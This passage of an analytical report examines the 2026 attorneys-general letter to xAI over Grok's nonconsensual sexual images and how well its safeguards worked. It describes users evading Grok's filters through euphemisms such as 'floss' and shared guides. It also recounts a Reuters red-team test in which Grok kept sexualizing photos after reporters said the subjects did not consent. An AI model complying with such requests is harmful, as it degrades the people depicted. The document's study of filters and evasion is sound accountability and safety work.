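Tong called Grok a "monster" that Musk and xAI had unleashed, and said the coalition was prepared to use "all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued. Wisconsin's Josh Kaul, who had signed the same text, was more careful than anyone else. In the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), his office attributed its claims about the abuse to "public reporting" and its claim that the volume had fallen to what xAI "has indicated".

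### The harm, and who suffered it

The attorneys general wrote that people use "nudify" tools to embarrass, intimidate and exploit others by "taking away their control over how their bodies and likenesses are portrayed". By this reasoning, an image can do harm without showing nudity. A woman loses that control when strangers alter a picture to show her in a bikini against her will, whether or not a criminal statute covers the result. This is why the coalition's demands extend to bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses.

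The attorneys general called women and girls the "overwhelming target", which fits the findings of Bouchaud and the Centre for Information Resilience. They added that users were harassing "public figures and ordinary social media users alike", a line quoted in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Ordinary users generally don't have the lawyers and publicists that celebrities do, so they have to rely on reporting posts.

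The evidence on scale is less precise than the announcements suggest. North Carolina quoted the New York Times estimate, which averages 200,000 images a day. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) used a different count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 for the day, reasonably close to the Times's average. (Social Media Today gave a number similar to the hourly figure as a daily total, which is too low by a factor of about 24.) The District of Columbia's office wrote of "tens of thousands" of exploitative images.

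Only the District's figure refers specifically to pictures of real people altered without their consent, and the office gave no source for it. Even that figure, tens of thousands of pictures in a few weeks, would make the problem severe.

The attorneys general cited an analysis of 20,000 Grok images in which over half showed people "in minimal attire", "even those appearing to be children", as quoted in The Daily Campus' *Attorney General Tong leads bipartisan action against AI chatbot Grok* (2026). The figures match Bouchaud's study, which put children at 0.15% of the whole sample, so the wording could mislead readers into thinking that children made up a large part of that half. But 0.15% of several million pictures is still thousands, so the concern is valid even at the lower proportion.

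The attorneys general also referred to photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity. Reporters had found that the @Grok account generally did not produce full nudity, so this description fits the standalone app and website better. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) noted that Wired had reported far fewer limits on Grok Imagine outside X. If the images came from there, the worst material in the letter was produced on services that X's 14 January announcement had left out.

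### Whether the design was to blame

The attorneys general wrote that Grok's ability to make nonconsensual pictures looked like "a feature, not a bug". They gave three reasons: xAI had "purposefully developed" its text models to hold explicit conversations, built an image generator with a "spicy mode" for explicit content, and repeatedly advertised these abilities. They concluded that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design".

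All three grounds are true, but they only partly support the conclusion. They show that xAI chose to offer sexual content and used it to attract customers, so it had more reason than most companies to expect abuse. But the bikini edits that filled X at the New Year did not require spicy mode, and a company can sell pornography featuring invented adults without intending for anyone to undress a stranger.

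The design of the editing tools is better evidence, because X let strangers alter other people's photographs by default and the @Grok account published the results. Jackson called the abuse "entirely predictable", and xAI had received warnings. When the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate Grok Imagine in August 2025, it cited research that found 102 million images of real people in one popular training dataset, gathered from places such as school sites, LinkedIn and Flickr. xAI does not disclose its training data, but the federation thought it probably contained many real photographs too. A generator trained on real faces may produce close likenesses of them even when nobody uploads a picture.

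The law firm Kelley Drye reads the attorneys general as expecting xAI to exercise reasonable responsibility and oversight once it learns of harmful use, not as accusing it of designing the platform for malicious purposes. Their wording mostly supports this reading. They say xAI built explicit features "purposefully", but qualify the claim that it encouraged abuse with "seemed" and "appeared". Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, said without such qualifiers that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography.

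xAI's answer to the charge is that users did it. In November 2026 the company said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The attorneys general had never disputed that such people existed. They used the same phrase themselves, as The Center Square's *Nessel joins 35 AGs pressing xAI on sexual AI images* reported, and wanted xAI to suspend them. In their view a user's guilt does not excuse the company that handed over the tool, any more than a company's carelessness excuses the user.

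### Other tools and the connection to X

According to Social Media Today, Musk's main complaint was that other apps could do the same and that regulators were not pursuing them as vigorously. He was right about the other apps. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), a January letter from members of the US Senate, cites a Wired report about an exchange on Reddit. One user asked for a photo of a woman in a sari to be altered to show her in a bikini, and another promptly supplied the picture. Reddit later removed the community where they posted, which was devoted to evading AI safety measures.

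The complaint about unequal treatment does not apply well to these attorneys general. Some of them had already asked search engines to steer people away from deepfake tools and payment companies to refuse service to sellers of those tools, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Jackson had also pressed Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other companies in 2025 over chatbots that had inappropriate conversations with children.

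The attorneys general acknowledged in their letter that "other companies are also responsible," but said Grok deserved special attention because xAI was "unique among the major AI labs" in connecting image generation tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

Taken literally, this is too strong. Meta, by most accounts a major AI developer, had built an image-generating assistant into Facebook and Instagram, which have more users than X. Grok differed in that it altered strangers' photographs and published the results in the same thread. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, made the comparison more carefully in remarks quoted by PhillyVoice, saying that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

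This argument justifies special attention to the @Grok account and the editing button. It gives less reason to treat the standalone app differently from its rivals, since pictures made there stay private until somebody shares them. For the app, the attorneys general had to rely on the content of the images, which was worse.

### The paywall

The coalition also asked xAI to ensure that its safeguards reduced the making of these images "throughout X and the Grok platform", rather than only placing it "behind a paywall". The British government had made the same objection with its phrase "premium service". Charging for image generation also gives the company a financial interest in the requests it is supposed to stop.

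Early reports on the subscriber limit gave the attorneys general grounds for concern. On 12 January, three days after Grok began telling users that images were for subscribers, Fortune (2026) wrote that the chatbot still appeared to be producing thousands of sexualized deepfakes of women and children. NYU Stern pointed out on 15 January that subscribers could still use Grok to undress women in pictures under the limit. Neither report distinguishes carefully between the @Grok account and other ways of using Grok, and NBC News had found on 9 January that the @Grok account had largely stopped producing such images.

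The criticism was partly out of date for the @Grok account when the attorneys general wrote, because the 14 January block also applied to subscribers.

The paywall covered only some ways of generating images with Grok, and the others were still free when the limit took effect. The attorneys general's demand to reduce image production across every version of Grok is therefore stronger than their objection to charging money.

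### Harm already done

Even if xAI's filters had worked perfectly from 14 January, the pictures from the previous weeks would still have existed, and the attorneys general made this a separate part of their case. They wrote that "having created these NCII tools" and let them "run rampant for a time", xAI had to "do more than disable their use". According to Kelley Drye, they also objected that X had failed to act on users' requests to take down nonconsensual pictures.

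Better filters cannot resolve this objection, and the available evidence supports it. Some of the apparent images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public a week after the first restriction, and X had told Ashley St. Clair that some of the pictures she reported broke no rule. In such a case, the image stays up even after the victim has done everything the platform asks.

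It is unclear how much xAI could do about the existing images. X can delete a post, but neither X nor xAI can recall a file that somebody has downloaded, so nobody could fully meet the demand to "eliminate" the images. The federal Take It Down Act would not require companies to remove such images on request until May, but the attorneys general urged xAI to honour requests before then. They had a good moral argument for not waiting, and could also rely on whatever their own states' laws already required.

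### A standard for the industry

The attorneys general told xAI that its steps would "establish industry benchmarks" for protecting adults and children, because its size and market share made it "a market leader in artificial intelligence." They also said that xAI was investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI and so was obliged to devote enough attention and money to preventing harm. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026) quotes this passage.

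The point about money is persuasive. A small developer might say it cannot afford to test a product against obvious abuse, but xAI could hardly make that claim.

The claim to market leadership is more doubtful, because many more people used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Virginia signed the letter in January, but when it sued Musk's companies in November, its attorney general, Jay Jones, called Grok a "lagging product" that they had pushed by stripping out safeguards, Rankin reported. Each description suited the argument being made at the time. The later one fits the theory of a company taking risks to catch up, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that others would look to xAI for their standards.

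The prediction about benchmarks may come true even if competitors do not admire xAI. Kelley Drye expected the attorneys general to ask other AI platforms for the same protections, and that pressure would spread the standard. Some protections would not transfer, such as a setting that stops Grok from editing a user's posts, because a company that runs only a chatbot has no posts to protect.

### What the letter could achieve

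In their joint letter, the attorneys general raised "serious concerns" that Grok's output "may violate" state and federal laws on intimate images and child abuse material. The letter was not legally binding and did not allege that xAI had broken a particular law. Kwame Raoul of Illinois was similarly cautious in his own statement, saying that the images may violate the law "in some cases".

Kelley Drye said that most of the signing states had announced no formal investigation and were relying on the "power of the pen and press". Arizona was an exception, where Attorney General Kris Mayes had recently opened an investigation, according to *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, a State AG Report bulletin from the law firm Cozen O'Connor. Kelley Drye added that attorneys general write such letters even where they may lack a clear path to enforcement.

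xAI could therefore have ignored the letter without immediate penalty, but two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, sued under their consumer protection statutes on 23 November, ten months to the day after the letter.

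## The further safeguards the attorneys general demanded

The attorneys general did not design safeguards for xAI. They named the results they wanted and told the company to explain how it would achieve them, and Kelley Drye accordingly described the demands as requests for information in a continuing dialogue. As Caribbean Life set them out, xAI had to say how it would:

1. stop Grok from producing CSAM and NCII, including pictures of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing or suggestive poses
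2. eliminate the nonconsensual images that Grok had already produced
3. suspend the users who made them and report those users to the authorities
4. give X users control over whether Grok can edit their content, with at least an easy way to keep the @Grok account from answering their posts or editing their images for somebody else
5. make sure its safeguards reduced the production of NCII throughout X and Grok, and did more than put it behind a paywall

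Published versions of the demands differ slightly. Wisconsin's announcement, which WisPolitics carried, lists four and omits the one about the paywall. State AG Report lists all five, and limits the demand that xAI report users to cases "where appropriate". Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel was blunter than the joint text, saying in *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) that the company must "immediately disable" Grok's ability to make such material.

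### Where Grok could refuse

Nessel's office also wrote that Grok should be "no longer capable" of producing the images. Taken literally, that is an absolute standard, which xAI could be certain of meeting only by switching off its image tools. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* noted that xAI could have done this at any point and kept image generation off until it had fixed the problem. An operator that wants to keep its generator running has to make it refuse some pictures and allow others. The operator can intervene while training the model, when a user types a request, when a user supplies a photograph, and when the picture is finished.

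The first safeguard is in training, because a model can draw only on what it has learned. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give the example of DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app that could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. A developer can use this limit deliberately by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data. But Ding and colleagues also cite research showing that models could still generate CSAM after developers had filtered the data. This is probably because a model that has learned what children look like, and separately what adult nudity looks like, can combine the two. xAI also cannot simply leave nudity out, because Musk wants Grok to show nudity of invented adults.

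Checking the typed request takes little computing power, because the system can refuse before it generates a picture. The simplest check is a list of forbidden words, which Grok's users had already evaded with words such as "floss". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Huo of NPR that clever and motivated users would look for ways to fool such a list. A language model that reads the whole request does better, since it can recognise what a user means by "dress her in floss". But the wording may not reveal the user's intent, since a stalker or someone making a holiday card could type "get her ready for the beach".

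The operator can also check whether a photograph shows a person and, if it does, refuse to edit it or allow only certain edits, such as changing the background. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), sent to regulators on 5 January, says that Grok Imagine had made it somewhat harder to use real photos when the federation first complained in August 2025. The "Edit Image" button that X added in December made it easier, because the photograph was already on the screen.

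The last check, on the finished picture, is the hardest to evade by rewording a request because it depends on what the image shows. For edits, the system can compare the result with the original to detect undressing, such as a woman's dress being replaced with a bikini. That comparison would still allow somebody to remove a stranger from the background of their own beach photo. It doesn't work for images made from text alone, because there is no original to compare. Checking the finished picture also takes more computation than checking the request, since the system has already generated any picture it rejects.

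Operators can combine these checks. If a check on the request and a check on the picture each miss one abusive case in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But their mistakes are often related. A borderline case, such as a sheer dress or an only somewhat suggestive pose, is likely to get past both.

### Real or invented, child or adult

The attorneys general wanted to protect real people, and Musk's rule for adult content likewise depends on whether the person is "imaginary". Software cannot reliably tell from a picture whether a person is real, because a good generator makes faces that look as real as photographs. Face recognition would help with celebrities, but most of the women in the January threads were not celebrities, and building a face database of private individuals to protect them would create a new privacy problem.

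For photographs, the workable approach is to presume that everyone in them is real. xAI would then refuse some edits of invented people and some that people wanted of themselves, which is a modest loss. Text-only requests are harder. The system can block names, but a user can describe a well-known actress without naming her, and the generator may produce a face close to hers. xAI would have to compare the finished picture with known faces or stop making photorealistic sexual images of anyone.

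Age raises a similar problem with worse consequences. An invented person has no date of birth, so their age can be judged only by appearance, and neither people nor software can tell 17 from 19 that way. An operator can set the cutoff for apparent age well above 18, much as shops check the identification of anyone who looks under 25. It then refuses sexual images of many young-looking adults so that fewer images of children get through. xAI ought to accept that trade, because no one has a strong claim to a computer-made nude of a person who might be 17.

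xAI's adult mode makes the problem much larger than it needs to be. A generator that refuses all sexual imagery seldom has to judge anybody's age, though it must still recognise a child in swimwear or a suggestive pose. A generator that offers nudity has to get the age right every time somebody asks for it.

### What a 1% miss rate means

Any filter lets some abuse through and refuses some harmless requests. Making it stricter reduces the missed abuse but increases the mistaken refusals. The number of both errors depends on how many requests the filter handles, and Grok received a very large number in early January.

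In the following example, Grok receives 500,000 image requests a day, of which 200,000 are abusive and 300,000 are harmless. These numbers are rounded from the Times's figures and overstate the abuse, since some of the sexualized images showed fictional or consenting adults. All the error rates are hypothetical because xAI has not published its own.

| Filter setting (invented) | Share of abusive requests missed | Share of harmless requests refused | Abusive images made per day | Harmless requests refused per day |
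|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 1% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Medium | 1% | 5% | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 60,000 |

A filter that missed 1% of abusive images would have blocked 198,000 a day, but it would also have let through 18,000 over the nine days that the Times studied. xAI could then truthfully say that it had stopped 99% of the abuse, while the attorneys general could truthfully say that Grok was producing thousands of illegal or degrading images a week.

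The example also assumes that people give up after one refusal. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of succeeding at least once. Determined users do better because they learn from each refusal and from one another, and a phrase that works for one person can be used by others until xAI finds it. Ding and colleagues report that Grok users have gathered in Telegram groups to make such images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were circulating publicly in June.

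Moving the filter from the medium setting in the table to strict would prevent 1,800 abusive images a day but cause 45,000 more wrong refusals, or 25 for each abusive image prevented. That seems worthwhile for a toy that alters photographs, because refusing a harmless edit wastes a few seconds and may annoy the user, which is far less harmful than an undressed picture of a woman appearing under her own post. It would seem less worthwhile if the refusals fell heavily on particular people, such as swimmers, dancers or shops that sell underwear, who might find the tool useless.

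The pressure to loosen the filter grows after a scandal passes. Suppose abusive requests fall to 5,000 of the 500,000 a day. The medium filter would correctly refuse 4,950 requests and wrongly refuse 24,750, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes, though the filter is no worse than before. Users would complain, and to an engineer reading their complaints, the filter would look nearly always wrong. The attorneys general therefore had a practical reason to ask that the safeguards be "durable", especially since Grok's refusals of May 2025 had already lapsed once.

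xAI says that it continues to work on the filters. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quoted a company statement of 23 November, according to which xAI meant the protections to turn down every request for "explicit images of minors or real people". The company added that it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics. "Explicit" is a narrower word than the attorneys general used. They wanted Grok to refuse bikinis and suggestive poses too, and X's own January announcement had covered bikinis. The November wording may only be shorthand, but a company that had met the wider demand would have had every reason to mention it.

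### Removing what Grok had already made

X could find and remove the January images without waiting for victims to find and report them, because the @Grok account posted them itself and X can search that account's posts. Conger and colleagues had already used AI models to sort half a million of the images. X could do the same with all 4.6 million and have people check the ones the software selected.

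The labour would be affordable. If software flagged three million images and a checker spent ten seconds on each (an assumed but reasonable pace), the job would take about 8,300 hours, or four to five years of full-time work for one person. A team of fifty could finish in little more than a month. X could also delete everything flagged without checking it. This would remove some harmless pictures, but their makers could easily generate them again. By comparison, Clubic reported that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing.

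Copies are harder to deal with because a user who downloaded an edit can repost it from another account. Platforms look for copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each banned picture and comparing new uploads with it. The better fingerprints still match after resizing and small changes, but may fail after a heavy crop or a further AI edit. Even perfect matching on X would leave copies on other sites and in private chats.

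In January, CNHI, covering the letter, reported that xAI stressed its existing efforts to find, remove and report child abuse material and to enforce X's rules on nonconsensual sexual imagery. In June, Clubic, citing a Wired investigation, reported that dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official were still accessible that week on xAI's own site, grok.com. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered the same findings. Whether the images dated from January or later, xAI controlled the pages they were on, so the difficulty of removing copies from other sites does not excuse its failure to remove these.

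A single clean-up would also not be enough if Grok kept generating more banned content. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found the chatbot still doing so in September.

### Suspending and reporting users

People made their requests either in public, by tagging the @Grok account, or through xAI's own app, so the company is much better placed than any victim to identify them. Suspending accounts takes little effort and can also make the filters more effective. If each request to undress somebody has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, locking an account after three refusals keeps the user from trying ten times. A free account is easy to replace, however, so this works best when opening a new one requires a payment card or other proof of identity.

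The mistakes would be serious, particularly in reports to the police. A filter cannot distinguish someone who edits their own photograph to show them in a bikini from someone who does it to a photograph of an ex-girlfriend. The condition "where appropriate" in State AG Report's version is therefore sensible. X could suspend a user for a bikini edit that broke its rules without reporting them to the police when no crime had occurred. Sexual images of children should always be reported, and a large number of doubtful reports about adults would make those reports harder for investigators to find.

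It is unclear how many users X and xAI have suspended or reported over Grok's images, so outsiders cannot tell whether suspension was routine or rare. The Canadian figure of 126 removals counts posts, and one person may have made many of them. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the companies, in their November response to the lawsuits, said they work with law enforcement.

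xAI did take one step that the attorneys general had not asked for, which was to sue users. In July 2026 it brought a case against a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described it as the first of its kind, and Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that the images showed adults as well as children. A second suit followed in August, against an Arkansas photographer accused of turning pictures of young clients into sexually explicit material, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

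These cases may deter some would-be offenders, since a civil suit makes the offender's name public. But each suit takes months and a lot of lawyers' time, so xAI can sue only a handful of people. Lawsuits cannot replace routine suspension of the many thousands of users who probably took part in January.

### Letting people keep Grok away from their photographs

When X introduced the "Edit Image" button, users who disliked it had to find their own workarounds. Some suggested posting pictures as GIFs, because the button did not appear on them, but PetaPixel noted that this reduced image quality. Tools such as Nightshade and Glaze, which artists use to spoil images for AI training, did not stop the edits. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) added that anyone could still save a GIF or take a screenshot and load it into Grok.

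The attorneys general asked for better safeguards. At a minimum, they wanted users to have "the ability to easily prohibit" the @Grok account from replying to them or altering their pictures for others, according to the passage that Social Media Today quoted. They did not say whether this block should be on or off by default, which largely determines how many people it protects.

If permission is the default, Grok may edit a photograph unless its poster has objected; if refusal is the default, Grok needs the poster's agreement first. Suppose, for illustration, that only one user in ten ever changes the setting. Permission by default then leaves nine in ten exposed, including people who have never heard of Grok. Refusal by default protects those same users from the start, and anyone who wants to allow edits can opt in. Permission by default also requires every potential victim to act in advance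 against something that may never happen to her.

X would lose activity if Grok refused by default. Bouchaud found that people who tagged Grok in replies were almost always replying to somebody else's post, so requiring the poster's agreement would affect much of the account's image work. Some of that work is harmless or even valuable. People ask Grok to sharpen an old photograph, or to put a politician in a clown costume, which the politician would be unlikely to agree to. Most of these losses could be avoided if Grok refused by default only when an edit changes a person's body or clothing, with an exception for plainly satirical edits that are not sexual. This narrower rule would need another classifier, which would make its own errors, but recognising that a picture contains a person is far easier than deciding whether that person is real.

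In March 2026 X added a setting that let Grok alter users' uploads by default. Social Media Today reported that users could stop Grok from generating altered versions of an upload by switching off an option in the menu for uploading images and videos. Neither X nor xAI announced the setting. Users of the iOS app began to notice it, according to Engadget.

X's setting for blocking Grok from editing photos has narrow limits. AI Productivity's *X Lets You Block Grok From Editing Your Photos* found that people had to switch it on separately for each photograph, in the same place as warnings for nudity and violence. Weatherbed (2026) pointed out in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* that the small print limits the block to requests that tag @Grok. Engadget, relying on the same reporting, concluded that the setting stopped only edits requested by tagging Grok in a reply, and called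 it a "token gesture".

Social Media Today was more positive, saying the option could prove important and might save X millions of dollars in penalties. Engadget's view fits the letter better. The setting meets half of the minimum, since it blocks tagged edits of an image but does not stop the @Grok account from responding to a post. Users must also find the switch again for every picture, which most people would not call an easy way to prohibit edits. A single switch for the whole account would be simple for X to build and would have met the demand much better.

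Even the best version of this control would leave many people unprotected, because it belongs to whoever posts the photograph, who may not be the person in it. A woman with no X account has no setting to change, and neither does a child whose picture a relative posts. The Arkansas photographer allegedly worked from files he already had. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reported that, in a case three Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI, abusers took one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. No preference set on X would have helped her. These people's protection depends entirely on what Grok refuses to make, so user control can add to the filters but cannot make up for weak ones.

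### Fewer images everywhere, or only fewer users

The attorneys general asked xAI to reduce production everywhere, but they did not ask it to abandon its paywall. In practice, xAI would have to run the same checks on the @Grok account, the Grok tab, the editing button, the app and the website. This should cost relatively little because xAI controls all of them and can send requests and finished pictures through a shared filter.

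Removing the differences between locations would require a larger concession from xAI. Quartz observed that by geoblocking the images only where they are illegal, X conceded that Grok could still make them and that its limits could vary with the user's location. To meet the demand fully, xAI would have to apply the bikini rule to images of real people worldwide, and so refuse some pictures that are lawful where the user lives.

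The main change since January has been a wider paywall. By 19 March, xAI required a SuperGrok subscription to use Grok Imagine on both the standalone app and the website. That removed the largest gap in the January limit, which had left those two services free, but it also increased xAI's reliance on paywalls, which the attorneys general had warned about.

A paywall reduces harm if a filter also screens the requests. In the earlier example of 200,000 abusive requests a day and a 1% miss rate, a paywall that drove away nine-tenths of the requests would cut the number of abusive images from 2,000 a day to 200. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since the people most willing to pay for the tool may include those most determined to misuse it. According to Popular AI, Virginia's complaint says that people could still produce abusive images after the companies restricted some features to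 paying users.

The attorneys general also wanted evidence that production had fallen, which xAI could supply cheaply. Each week it could have trained staff sort a random sample of, say, 20,000 finished images from every version of Grok, then publish the share that broke its rules. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the sample would contain about 20 violations, give or take nine, which is precise enough to reveal a relapse. AI Forensics did something similar from outside for the public account, but only xAI can do it for the app and website, where conversations are private. xAI lacked reliable removal figures for those services, which suggests that it was not yet equipped to do this in early 2026.

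### xAI's answer

The Pennsylvania Attorney General spoke of "ongoing discussions" with xAI, so the company may have answered some of the questions privately. It is unclear whether xAI ever sent a written reply. The unannounced March photo setting looks like a response to the demand for user control, but X did not present it as one.

The statement of 23 November is a public answer to the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits. Dupré noted that its tone was much more serious than Musk's laughter in January. Its assurances about tighter protections and work with the police concern much the same subjects as xAI's meeting with the attorneys general before the letter.

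Oregon is now asking a court for a permanent injunction, and Virginia is asking for an order to stop the violations it alleges. An injunction could make some of the letter's requests binding, but only for conduct that each state proves unlawful. Popular AI pointed out that the wording of an injunction would determine what the companies must change and how much freedom their engineers keep in choosing the fix. A judge who ordered xAI to make Grok incapable of producing NCII would face the same difficulty as the attorneys general, because no filter has a zero error rate. An order that set a maximum error rate and required xAI to publish regular samples would be easier to enforce.

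## Whether the restrictions stopped the images

The attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, two weeks after the subscriber limit began and nine days after the block on revealing edits. The most careful tests of Grok appeared after the letter, so the attorneys general could not have relied on them, but the tests help show whether the coalition's doubts were justified.

### The evidence on 23 January

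The @Grok account was posting far fewer revealing pictures by then. Two findings from AI Forensics allow a rough estimate of the fall. Before the subscriber limit, verified users, who on X are mostly people who pay, made 22% of the account's images. Afterwards they made virtually all of them. If they kept asking at the same rate, the limit cut the account's output to 22 pictures for every 100 it had made before. The share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% to under 10%:

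- before: 100 pictures × 0.53 = 53 revealing pictures
- after: 22 pictures × 0.10 ≈ 2 revealing pictures

That is a fall of about 96%. The subscriber limit cut output by a factor of 4.5 and the change in content cut it by a factor of at least five, so the two contributed about equally. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", which fits the subscriber limit but largely leaves out the change in content. The estimate is rough because subscribers may have changed their habits, and some people may have subscribed to keep generating images.

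A fall of that size also helps to reconcile the NBC News finding that the account had largely stopped by 9 January with Fortune's report, three days later, of thousands of deepfakes. The count by Conger and colleagues averages 200,000 sexualized images a day at the height of the surge. An observer could fairly have called a drop to 4% of that dramatic, though it would still have left 8,000 images a day.

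Conger and colleagues checked the account again after the 14 January block. It now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They did not count how often this happened. These pictures were milder than those of early January, and many people would find them less humiliating. But strangers were still choosing what women appeared to wear, and the attorneys general had defined the harm as a loss of control over one's own likeness.

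Conger and colleagues reported, however, that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. PBS had reported much the same in the week of the announcement, in *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

AI Forensics also analysed about 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais dated the analysis to 19 January and reported that an "overwhelming majority" of the conversations showed nudity or sexual activity. The material included deepfakes of politicians and images of people the researchers suspected were minors. AI Forensics passed the images of suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

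The 2,000 conversations are weaker evidence than they may seem. AI Forensics gave no exact percentage and did not explain how it chose the conversations. Outsiders can see only shared conversations, and the users who share them may not be typical. Some of the conversations may also date from before 14 January. Most importantly, xAI allowed nudity of fictional adults, so much of this material may not have broken its rules. That permission does not cover the deepfakes of politicians or the suspected images of children.

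There was one small piece of evidence that the restrictions worked. On 20 January, Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image and got a refusal, along with a statement that xAI now blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing. One refusal is weak evidence, because a tool that complied with four in five requests would still refuse the fifth. Grok's description of its own safeguards is no more reliable than the apology a user prompted it to write in December.

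The evidence available to the attorneys general justified their cautious wording. It showed that the public account had improved a great deal, but that people could still make sexual images elsewhere in Grok. Nobody had yet published a count of how often Grok would undress real people in images made privately.

### The Reuters test

Soon afterwards, Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which carried the agency's findings, describes the fictional scenarios they used. They told Grok that the photographs showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented to the edit, sometimes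 adding that the person was shy, self-conscious about their body or a victim of abuse.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In one exchange, a London reporter told Grok that a male colleague had suffered abuse as a child and did not consent. Grok produced two images of him in a bikini, and it kept making sexualized pictures after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

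Of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, 31 included a warning that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. The Independent does not say how many of all 55 requests carried such warnings, so the exact success rates are unknown. If all ten failed requests included a vulnerability warning, Grok complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or 76%. If none did, it complied with all 31. The same reasoning puts the rate for requests that announced an intention to degrade somebody between 63% and 100%. Even on the figures most favourable to xAI, Grok complied with most requests of each kind.

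Over both batches, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it replied that the request was inappropriate only seven times. At other times it did not respond, returned a generic error, or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated, and the reporters could not always tell why. Drawing someone else protects the person in the photograph, and xAI may have intended it, but the errors could have been either a safeguard or a fault.

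#### Whether Grok improved between the two batches

The rate fell from 82% to 67%, which looks like progress. Reuters said it could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. A standard test compares the drop with the difference that luck alone tends to produce. Over both batches Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, or 75.5%, which gives:

z = (0.818 − 0.674) ÷ √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.144 ÷ 0.0875 ≈ 1.64

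The number under the division sign is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two batches this small. The observed drop is 1.64 times as large (z = 1.64). If Grok had not changed, a gap at least this big in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about three, so the results are consistent with either a substantial improvement or none.

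The uncertainty is even larger because the formula assumes that every request is independent. Some of the reporters' requests followed one another in the same conversation, and a chatbot that has complied once may be more likely to comply again. The batches may also have differed in their mix of photographs, reporters and scenarios. Even with independent requests, Reuters would have needed about 140 in each batch for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size.

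The compliance rate in the second batch is more informative than the drop from the first. Two weeks after the block, Grok still complied with 29 of 43 requests, which gives a 95% range of roughly 53% to 80%. xAI also had some notice, since Reuters ran the second batch five days after first asking for comment. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two batches, and xAI answered Reuters's questions with its usual "Legacy Media Lies".

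xAI later claimed that on 14 January it had extended the public account's measures to every version of Grok. Reuters' results are relevant to that claim because Reuters tested the chatbot, not the public account. Either the measures were not fully working at the end of January, or they failed on most requests of this kind.

#### How far the result reaches

The reporters wrote the 98 requests to find out whether, and under what circumstances, Grok would make nonconsensual images. The requests were not a random sample of what people ask Grok, so 82% and 67% are not estimates of how often abusers got what they wanted. As estimates of that, they could be too high or too low. Reporters who persist after a refusal will find more failures than a casual user would. But few abusers tell Grok that their victim objects, and requests that mention this should be the easiest to refuse.

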